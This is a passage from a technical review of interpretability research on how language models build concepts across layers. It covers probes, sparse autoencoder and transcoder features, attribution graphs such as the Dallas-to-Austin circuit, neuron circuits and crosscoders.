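A Concept Allocation Zone is the stretch of layers around one peak, from the low point before it to the low point after it. Concepts had 2.20 zones per model on average. Every layer belongs to a zone, and for causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone covers all 48 layers. Henry says that a zone marks where a concept is separable but doesn't locate the computation that produces it.

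When a concept had two peaks, the directions that separated the groups at the two depths were quite different. Over 34 cases, the average cosine between them ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. So a researcher who follows "credibility" from layer 9 to layer 45 may be following two features with the same label, or one feature whose direction turns gradually. Henry's data are consistent with both.

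In version 2 of the paper, from August 2026, Henry confirms none of the framework's seven predictions and retracts several claims from version 1, including the claim that concepts appear in a similar order in different models. In the new analysis, the typical rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was only 0.05. Representing each concept by its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone raises the correlation to 0.43, and a larger companion study with 17 concepts found 0.40, so there may be a moderate tendency toward a shared order that this analysis is too fragile to show.

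Henry also withdrew the conclusion that different models align at matching depths, and left that question to later work. Henry withdrew other claims too, including that a concept switches abruptly from one encoding to another, that instruction tuning moves concepts in a way that depends on the original model, and that the type of attention determines which layer is best for extracting a concept.

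The causal evidence for the zones is weak. Henry removed the direction between the two groups' averages and measured how much the separation fell. Removing this direction necessarily reduces the separation at that layer, so only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative. In a small test of the model's predictions, removing the direction at a peak did not have a clearly larger effect than removing it at a matched control layer.

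### A readable concept is not necessarily a computed one

All these curves describe what is in the residual stream after a layer. The concept may have come from an earlier layer, or the classifier may be constructing it from other information in the stream. A concept can also become easier to read without the layer adding any information about it. Suppose the averages of two groups of texts are 3 apart and the spread within each group is 6, so the separation is 3/6 = 0.5. If the next layer halves the spread and leaves the averages unchanged, the separation doubles to 1.

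Training the classifier on what a layer adds to the stream, as Bogdan also did, can narrow this down. But a neuron that erases a feature writes the feature's direction with a minus sign, which a classifier can detect just as well, so a layer that is deleting a concept can look like it is producing it.

Models also carry information that classifiers can read but the models don't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes models trained on sequences of nested brackets. At a closing bracket, classifiers can read depth, distance and the top of the stack (the most recent bracket still open). Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention from the closing bracket to the matching opening bracket ruined it. Blocking attention is a cruder intervention than removing a direction because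 it stops everything sent along that route, but the result for depth and distance doesn't depend on this comparison.

The layer where a concept is easiest to decode is not always a layer where it affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the parts of the image that show objects affected the answer, although a classifier could hardly decode the count from them. In the final layer, a classifier could decode the count from the same positions, but changing the activations there no longer affected the answer.

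*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. Linear methods could recover a word's broader category in all four models tested. In Qwen3 14B, however, changing the activations along the directions these methods found had only a weak effect on the predicted words.

A more informative approach is to start from the classifier, or probe, and work backwards. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the signal a probe reads back to the earlier features that produce it. It finds that the shape of the resulting graph, such as its average number of incoming connections, predicts the probe's accuracy at each layer. This method shows where the signal comes from but not whether the rest of the model depends on it, which requires a separate test.

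### Matching features between layers

Researchers have to choose a concept before they train a classifier to detect it. Sparse autoencoders trained at each layer produce thousands of features without requiring this choice, but researchers then have to match the features between neighbouring layers.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, tracked features between neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, using 24,576 features per layer and ten million tokens of text. They calculated the correlation between each feature's activations and those of every feature in the next layer. They counted a feature as passed on if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer, and as having disappeared if it did not. They counted a feature as new if it had no such match in the previous layer.

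Some features passed through many layers almost unchanged. A feature for panic, for instance, ran from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations of at least 0.96 at every step. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared from one layer to the next, and this share rose to about 80% in later layers.

The number of features that look new at each layer depends on the cutoff and on the SAEs, so it doesn't show that each layer replaces most of its features. The cutoff came from a person's judgments of whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing, and with a lower cutoff, many "new" features would count as old. Also, two SAEs trained on the same layer often share fewer than half of their features. Those comparisons use a different criterion, but they suggest that a large share of features would look new even if the layer had changed nothing.

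Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features were in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE fails to reproduce, and found no sign of them. They suspect that some features split or merged instead.

Another comparison gives some support to the matches themselves. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the automatically generated descriptions of features that keep nearly the same direction from layer 5 to layer 6. The similarity between descriptions was 0.68 for the most persistent pairs and 0.16 for the least persistent. The persistent features were overwhelmingly for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Scott", so the result is weak evidence about more abstract concepts.

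Persistence also seems to vary greatly between models. In Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, only 2 to 3% of features had a match in the neighbouring layer, according to *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026). This may mean that the model rebuilds its features at every layer, but here too the figure depends on the dictionaries and the matching rule.

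New features matter more than persistent ones for the adjacent-layer account. Balcells and colleagues looked for new features that behave like logical combinations of two earlier ones. To find ANDs, they measured necessity, the share of the later feature's activations in which the earlier feature was also active. If two earlier features each have a necessity of 0.99, they are active together at least 98% of the time that the later one is active. For example, a layer-1 feature for the Baltic region and another for place names, especially Estonian ones, each have a necessity of at least 0.999 for a layer-2 feature for Estonia.

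To find ORs, they reversed the measure and looked for pairs where the later feature almost always fires when the earlier one does. For example, two layer-0 features for names that contain "Life" both lead to a more general "Life" feature in layer 1.

The adjacent-layer account predicts these combinations, but the measures establish only one of the two conditions for each. High necessity shows that "Estonia" rarely fires without the other two features, but a true AND would also have to fire whenever both of them do. All three features could also be responding separately to the same word in the embedding.

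Ablation provided some causal evidence. When Balcells and colleagues set an earlier feature to zero, later features that correlated with it more strongly tended to change more, but the relationship was weak. Ablating one feature at a time also misses cases in which either of two features is enough to activate a later one.

Some groups of features became more specialised with depth. A feature in layer 5 detects "special" in several contexts, and a related one in layer 7 detects it in the titles of law enforcement officials. Almeida and colleagues most often found the opposite order, with the narrower concept first. Both results can be right, since combining features with AND gives a narrower feature than its inputs, and combining them with OR gives a broader one.

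### Sorting features by where they came from

Correlations require a lot of text. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compared directions instead, which takes only the weights of the SAEs. They used Gemma 2 2B, with separate SAEs for the stream after each layer, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. For a feature with direction f in the stream after a layer, they calculated three scores:

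s(R) = highest cosine between f and any feature in the stream before the layer

s(M) = highest cosine between f and any feature in the layer's MLP output

s(A) = highest cosine between f and any feature in the layer's attention output

If only s(R) is high, the layer probably carried over an existing feature. If s(R) is high and so is s(M) or s(A), the MLP or attention probably changed an existing feature. If s(R) is low but s(M) or s(A) is high, the MLP or attention probably created the feature. If all three are low, the method does not explain where the feature came from.

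The boundaries are not sharp. In one chain about particle physics, a layer-7 feature has s(R) = 0.3 and s(M) = 0.82. Laptev and colleagues treat it as an older feature to which the MLP added something about measurement, but with such a low s(R), one could as easily call it new.

They then ran the model on four kinds of text and checked which of a feature's closest matches were active when the feature was. In Gemma, the largest group overall was "from nowhere", meaning features whose closest matches were all inactive. The mix of groups showed little pattern up to layer 5. Features that came only from the MLP had a small peak around layer 18 and then became rarer, while features carried over from the previous stream became more common. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features.

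This seems at odds with the figures for GPT-2 small, where the later layers had the most turnover. The models and matching rules differ, so the results may not conflict, but the apparent mismatch is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from either.

Laptev and colleagues found that features from attention were rare in Gemma but common in Llama. They trained their own attention SAEs for Gemma and suspect they did not train them well enough. For Llama, they used SAEs that others had trained.

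To test whether the matches are causal, they removed a feature's closest match from the activations at one position and checked whether the feature switched off by the end of the layer. They did this in layers 6, 12 and 18. They also measured the feature's relative drop in strength, 1 − (new strength / old strength), which is 1 when the feature disappears.

Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so the ranking is informative. When a feature had several active matches, removing one had less effect, and switching the feature off usually required removing all of them. Many features stayed active even then, so they had other sources that the method missed.

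The test is not very demanding when the closest match points in nearly the same direction as the feature. Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.9 with the feature and is active at strength 5. Removing it subtracts about 4.5 from the residual stream along the feature's direction, before any neuron has reacted. A large drop is therefore almost guaranteed, and it mostly confirms that the residual stream is additive. The harder cases are features that an MLP computes from earlier features with quite different directions.

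### Existing features combined with MLP updates

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched for these cases as triples, written s + u → t. Here s is a feature in the stream before a layer, u is a feature in that layer's MLP output and t is a feature in the stream after the layer. In the example of "The parents", s might be "plural", u what the neuron writes and t "plural subject".

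Their main experiment covers the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained three SAEs with 33,024 features each, one for the stream after layer 7, one for the MLP output of layer 8 and one for the stream after layer 8. Then they recorded which features were active over 20 million tokens.

To measure how much the MLP changes t, they encoded the stream after layer 8 twice, with and without the MLP's output, and took the difference in t. At each position, they kept only the triples with the largest product of this difference and the strengths of s and u. This left 199 million candidates, which they reduced to 262,735 by removing those with too few examples and pruning further.

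They ranked the triples by an interaction score. With E[t | s, u] for the average strength of t at positions where both s and u are active, and likewise for the other terms, the score is

(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / standard deviation of t

Suppose t has an average strength of 0.1 overall, 0.5 when s is active and 1 when u is active. If the two contributions added up, the average with both active would be 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.4. If the actual average is 4, the excess is 2.6, and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of 5.2. A high score means that t is correlated with the combination of s and u, not just with one of them, but it doesn't show that the combination causes t.

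Droste and colleagues ran the causal test at positions where s and u were both active. They removed u from the MLP's output, encoded the stream again, and counted the effect as strong if t changed by at least two standard deviations on average, in either direction. In Pythia, 38,125 triples (14.5%) met this threshold.

They then checked whether Laptev and colleagues' method would have found these triples by calculating the cosine between the directions of s and t, and between those of u and t. When u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% of the triples had a strong effect, so a high cosine is a good sign that the MLP writes the feature directly. But only 3,211 triples met that threshold. Among the triples with strong effects, 88.0% had a cosine below 0.7 for both pairs.

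| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 (highest-ranked) |
| Strong effect | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effect, both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Strong effect, both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

The Gemma figures are weaker and cover only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A list of the 30,000 triples with the most similar u and t would have contained 68.2% of the strong effects, compared with 13.8% for a list based on s and t.

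The cutoff of 0.7 is very demanding for a feature built from several parts. If t is an equal mixture of three perpendicular ingredients, its cosine with each is only 0.58, and it takes seven to bring the cosine below 0.4. As evidence that similarity of directions is a poor guide to how features form, the 62.1% of strong effects in Pythia that fall below 0.4 on both pairs are therefore better than the 88.0%.

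The cutoff for a strong effect is lenient. Most features are off most of the time, which makes their standard deviation small. If t is active at 1% of positions with strength 5, its standard deviation is about 0.5, so a drop from 5 to 4 already counts as strong. An MLP feature active at strength 10 could have a cosine of only 0.3 with t and still lower t's activation by about 3, or six standard deviations. Some of the "missed" triples may therefore be ordinary direct contributions, in which a feature's high activation makes up for a poor match in direction.

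The ablation also tests only one of the two links in a triple. Droste and colleagues removed u but left s in place, using s only to choose which positions to examine. In a separate test on the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, removing s had a strong effect on u in 91.9% of pairs, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. That median is less extreme than it looks, because a feature active at about one position in 1,650 changes by that much just by switching off.

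The two tests make it likely that many existing features influence the MLP's output, and that this output changes the features in the stream. They don't establish that t needs both s and u. Testing that would require comparing the effects of removing s, removing u and removing both.

The counts also don't show where s came from. They would be the same whether layer 7 wrote s or s had been in the stream since the first layer, like the panic feature in GPT-2 small. The triples therefore support the weakest version of the adjacent-layer account, in which a layer computes its features from whatever is in its input. They don't test the stronger version, in which the previous layer wrote most of the relevant inputs.

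## Intermediate concepts in multi-step answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it may have memorised the answer from similar sentences. If it takes two steps, "Dallas" should activate a "Texas" feature, which should in turn affect the answer, even though the prompt never mentions Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found such a feature and tested both links. This is probably the clearest case so far of a language model building one concept from another.

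### How to draw an attribution graph

Their main tool was an attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

The method starts by replacing the model's MLPs with a transcoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to later layers as well as its own. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so for each prompt the researchers calculate the difference and add it back as "error nodes". These keep the numbers correct, but they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them, so the researchers can't trace a computation back past an error node.

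Next, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values from the original run. This leaves only additions and multiplications by constants between one feature's output and a later feature's input. A feature's total input is then exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes, where

contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

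The weight combines the direct virtual weight with the connections through attention heads. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what a head moved but not why it attended to that word.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature which raises the score of "Austin" receives these inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
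| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Error node | | | 0.3 | 7.5% |

The total is 4. If this is above the feature's threshold, the feature fires at strength 4 and contributes to other features in the same way.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers work out each source's share of a feature's input (ignoring signs), multiply the shares along each path to the answer, and add the results. For example, if "Texas" gets 75% of its input from "Dallas", and "Austin" gets 50% of its input from "Texas" and 12.5% directly from "Dallas", then the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.125 = 50%. They then delete whatever has the least influence on the answer. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share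 of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. People group the remaining features by hand, so "Texas" in the final diagram stands for several features with related meanings.

With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the real model works the same way. To test that, the researchers change the activation of a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

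### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to the answer without passing through "Texas", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with something closer to memorisation.

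Lindsey and colleagues tested the links between feature groups by setting each group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

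The same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" produces a matching graph, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "Sacramento" in place of "Austin". The researchers then activated the California features from this second prompt in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but for some the new features had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

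Suppressing "Dallas" tests how "Texas" forms, while the swap tests whether the answer depends on it. Both are needed because the swap alone would not show where "Texas" came from, and with the suppression alone, "Texas" could be a by-product that nothing later used.

The interventions were strong, though. Transcoder features never take negative values in normal operation, so setting one to a negative value does more than remove it. The injected California features may also have outweighed the shortcut, so we can't infer from the swap how much the normal answer depends on "Texas" and how much on the shortcut.

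The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model. It holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any feature before that layer has to change as the graph's direct connections predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, which could have differed from the graph's predictions.

In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's predicted influence on later features with the actual effect of ablating it, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also changed features in both the real model and the frozen replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. A single link in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain, and a chain like the one through "Texas" needs its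 own test.

The Dallas case shows that models can build answers this way, but it doesn't show how often they do. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The Dallas case also doesn't favour the adjacent-layer account over its rivals, because a contribution in the graph can cross any number of layers.

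### Sums and rhymes

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These activate an intermediate feature for "6 + 9", which activates features for sums that end in 5. A parallel route estimates the sum at around 92, and the two routes together give 95.

To see why the model needs the "6 + 9" feature, suppose we want a single neuron that fires whenever two digits add up to 5. Its total input is one term for the first digit plus one term for the second (and a bias), so

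total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. The neuron then also fires for a sum of 4 or 6. An ordinary neuron therefore can't detect "sums to 5" directly from the two digits, and neither can a transcoder feature. A gated neuron is less limited because it multiplies two weighted sums, and it can get these four cases right.

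The interventions mostly fit this description. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the "6 + 9" features and the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, while the estimate of the sum's size changed little. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

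The need to rhyme can also activate an intermediate concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated one for "green" instead, which changed the probability of the final word only when they did so at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The "rabbit" feature influences a word several positions later, so attention has to carry its effect there.

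### Tracing what a classifier reads

A graph that starts from the model's next word misses concepts that the model represents but doesn't express. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* starts instead from the score of a linear classifier, θ · x, where θ is the classifier's weights and x is the residual stream at some layer. Like a neuron's input, this score splits into contributions from everything that earlier parts of the model added to the residual stream.

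The paper applies this to classifiers for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, the toxicity score rises most sharply at layer 22, but two features in the first layer account for most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong swear words and slurs. The seemingly abstract concept of toxicity near the top of the network is therefore largely based on detecting offensive words in the first layer.

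The truthfulness classifier, at layer 14, relies partly on a layer-9 feature for place names. This makes sense because its data includes false statements like "The capital of France is Berlin". But the layer-9 feature doesn't encode where Berlin is, so the classifier may be detecting the kind of sentence as well as whether it is true. A sentiment feature in layer 6 has a similar problem, since it responds to positive superlatives even when they are part of a name.

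These sources are far from the adjacent layer. The cross-layer transcoder exaggerates this distance somewhat, because it lets a first-layer feature write directly to every later layer and can hide work done in the layers between. In the example prompts, the graphs for neighbouring layers share about 90% of their features from about layers 8 to 12 onward. We would expect this overlap if the concept mostly stays in the residual stream and each layer changes it only a little.

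The paper also tests whether the same features determine the classifier's score and the next word. For toxicity in Gemma, the average score was 102.5. Ablating the features that appeared only in the classifier's graph lowered it to 41.3 but didn't change the next word on any prompt. Ablating the features that appeared only in the next word's graph lowered the average score only to 101.8 but changed the next word on every prompt.

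The design is partly responsible for this apparently clean separation between recognising toxicity and choosing a word, because each set leaves out every feature that appeared in the other graph. Ablating the features shared by both graphs lowered the score even further, to 36.5, and changed the next word on 38% of prompts. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Ablating the features found only in the classifier's graph changed the next word on 25% of prompts in Gemma and had almost no effect on the score in Llama.

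### Single neurons as the steps

The intermediate concepts described so far are transcoder features, and a different transcoder might have found different ones. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by tracing circuits in the model's own neurons. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect subject-verb agreement.

They got such small circuits by measuring neurons before the MLP's output weights mix them. Each neuron in this model can write to all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. A researcher who selected output dimensions instead might have to keep thousands of them to preserve one neuron's effect, along with whatever other neurons wrote there. The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, which pushes training toward aligning useful signals with individual neurons. The output dimensions are not special in this way, because (ignoring details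 of normalisation) one could rotate them and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model does.

Arora and colleagues rank neurons using the same kind of freezing as attribution graphs, but they halve the credit for gated neurons, whose output is the product of two factors. The standard calculation credits the full output to each factor. If the factors are 3 and 4, for example, the output is 12, but the credit adds up to 24.

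The circuits contain few neurons but many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per neuron, to recover more than 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. The car detector was much simpler to describe, as a combination of windows and wheels.

The important neurons also differ by position in the sentence. In examples like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers, and several of them respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model chooses the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the last layers and relate to verb forms. Attention has to carry the subject's number from "secretaries" to "cars".

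Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups like those of Lindsey and colleagues:

| Group | Number of neurons | Layers (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
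| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

Multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group, changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 questions about different cities. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because disrupting the last step reveals the result of the one before it.

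The two studies found similar groups despite using different models and units, which makes it less likely that "Texas" is just a product of the transcoder. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions were meaningful, and some of the labels fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The other, in layer 5, responds to various places in Texas, so one could equally call it a "Texas" neuron and conclude that the model had already gone from city to state by that layer.

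The table only modestly supports the adjacent-layer account. The "Dallas" neuron is in layer 5 and one "Texas" neuron is in layer 6, but the other "Texas" neuron is in layer 21. We can't tell from their positions which connections matter, since that neuron could get its input from layer 20, from layer 6 or from another word.

### When a transcoder feature is a neuron

If single neurons work this well, a transcoder may often be rediscovering them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder feature has one direction that it reads and one that it writes. They called it a neuron feature if both directions had a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same neuron. (They counted a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because strong activations of each sign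 respond to different inputs.)

Neuron features make up a fairly small part of most dictionaries, but they are active much more often than other features. These are their average shares of all active features in some of the models:

| Model | First half of the layers | Second half of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (smaller of two versions) | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
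| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

Across all 13 models, the median share was 27% in the first half of the layers and 51% in the second, though in two models the share was higher in the first half. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises gradually from near zero in the first layers and passes 50% around the middle, which a simple comparison of the two halves doesn't show.

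A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output, which is a sum of the neurons' contributions, so it is unsurprising that some of its features match individual neurons. If no feature reproduces the contribution of a neuron that fires strongly and often, the error will be large. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that neurons represent the concepts that matter in the model's computation.

To test which features recur across training runs, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In a design that keeps a fixed number of features active for each token, a dictionary of about 260,000 features contained about 14,200 neuron features. About 89% of these had a close match in the other run, compared with about 3% of the remaining features.

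Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features recur reliably, but this doesn't hold for JumpReLU. Most of the public transcoders they studied use this design, which gives each feature its own threshold. About 67,000 features had a match in the other run, and only about 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore matched no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what those features are.

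A different test favours neurons more clearly. For every token, it measures how a small change in each number of the MLP's input would change each number of its output, and compares the transcoder's responses with the MLP's own. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two had a cosine of only about 0.3. The neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. This suggests that the other features, even the stable ones, reproduce little of how the MLP responds to its input. But the test covers only very small changes, so these features could still matter when they switch on or off.

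### Word pairs, colours and depth

Transcoder features detect narrow patterns much better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers for the single feature or neuron that best detected each one. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated it contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The gap was smaller in Qwen 3 4B, at 21.7% against 0.6%. The advantage also depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained, since one trained with a more ordinary method reached only 2.6% in Qwen.

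The information is still present in the neurons, because a classifier using eight neurons instead of one could almost perfectly distinguish texts that contained the pair from texts that contained only one of its words. This fits Adler and colleagues' view that features are sets of neurons, although the model may not use these sets. Gemma 4 26B, which has far more neurons and uses only some of them for each token, had a matching neuron for 20.1% of the pairs. This may be because features don't have to share neurons as much when there are more of them.

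Sets of neurons also represent concepts in later layers. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each are active in layer 22, rather than one dedicated "red" neuron. The transcoder forms cleaner "red" features by combining two to four neurons. By contrast, in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where other researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons, transcoder features that match those neurons account for most of the effect on addition. Ablating these features' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

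In the strongest version of the adjacent-layer account, each layer combines individual neurons from the layer before. These results mean that the account's accuracy depends on depth. In the first few layers, the requirement that inputs come from the layer before is easy to meet because there are few other layers to draw on, but single neurons represent patterns like word pairs poorly. In later layers, single neurons describe a large share of the activity, but each layer can draw on dozens of earlier layers. Finding "Texas" and "Austin" neurons many layers apart is what one would expect if later layers draw directly on much earlier ones.

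Even in late layers, a neuron may be a good unit of analysis only when it fires strongly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but across its full range of activations the neuron is noticeably harder to interpret. Reading "neuron 3093 is active" as "Texas" in a circuit may therefore be right on the Dallas prompt and wrong on most of the other text that weakly activates the neuron.

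## Features computed by several layers together

Several layers can compute a feature together, each writing part of it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) called this cross-layer superposition. The feature is spread over neurons in different layers, whereas in ordinary superposition those neurons are all in one layer.

To see how this could work, let x be the residual stream as it enters the MLP of layer 5, and let m5 and m6 be the functions that the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 compute. Ignoring attention, the stream after both layers is

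x + m5(x) + m6(x + m5(x))

If the relevant neurons in layer 6 don't respond to anything layer 5 wrote, then m6(x + m5(x)) equals m6(x) for those neurons, and the sum becomes x + m5(x) + m6(x). A single layer containing both sets of neurons would compute the same sum. Lindsey and colleagues describe such layers as almost parallel branches, and think the arrangement may be natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

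### Working in parallel or in sequence

The "plural subject" neuron from the toy example had input weights (1, 1, 0) and bias −2, and it added (0, 0, 3) when the running sum was (2, 1, 0). If layers 5 and 6 instead each have a copy of this neuron that adds only (0, 0, 1.5), both copies fire at strength 1, so the plural-subject number is 1.5 after layer 5 and 3 after layer 6. The copy in layer 6 has zero weight on that number, so layer 5's output doesn't change how strongly it fires.

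If the neuron in layer 6 instead has input weights (0, 0, 1), no bias and output weights (0, 0, 1), it reads the 1.5 from layer 5 and adds another 1.5. The number is again 1.5 after layer 5 and 3 after layer 6, but now layer 5 creates the feature and layer 6 amplifies it. Probing each layer could not distinguish this case from the parallel one.

In a multi-step circuit, the plural subject would be an intermediate feature that layer 6 uses to compute a different one. For example, layer 6 might read the plural-subject number and write to a fourth number that raises the score of "are".

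An experiment can distinguish the three cases by hiding layer 5's output from layer 6 while leaving it in the stream for later layers. The plural-subject number still reaches 3 in the parallel case but stays at 1.5 with amplification. In the multi-step circuit, the fourth number stays at zero.

The adjacent-layer account describes only the multi-step circuit. In the parallel case, layer 6 uses information that was already in the residual stream before layer 5 added anything. The six redundant neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words beginning with a vowel may be an example of this parallel case. But nobody has blocked the earlier neurons' output from reaching the later ones, so some of the later neurons could be amplifying the earlier ones.

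### One dictionary for many layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are poorly suited to features that several layers compute together, because each SAE covers a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features are present in five successive layers, and the MLPs of the third and fourth layers combine them into a new one. Separate SAEs would list each original feature five times and the new one three times, giving 13 features where three would be enough. Many of the connections between those 13 would only show that a feature persists from one layer to the next.

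Their solution was the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads from and writes to many layers at once. With a_l for the activations at layer l and f for the list of feature strengths, it computes

f = ReLU(sum over layers of E_l a_l + b)

reconstruction of a_l = D_l f + b_l

where E_l and D_l are matrices that training sets separately for each layer, and b and b_l are constants. Each feature therefore has one strength for the whole model but a different direction at each layer. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, which is

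sum over features of f_i × (sum over layers of the length of d_i,l)

where d_i,l is the vector that feature i writes at layer l.

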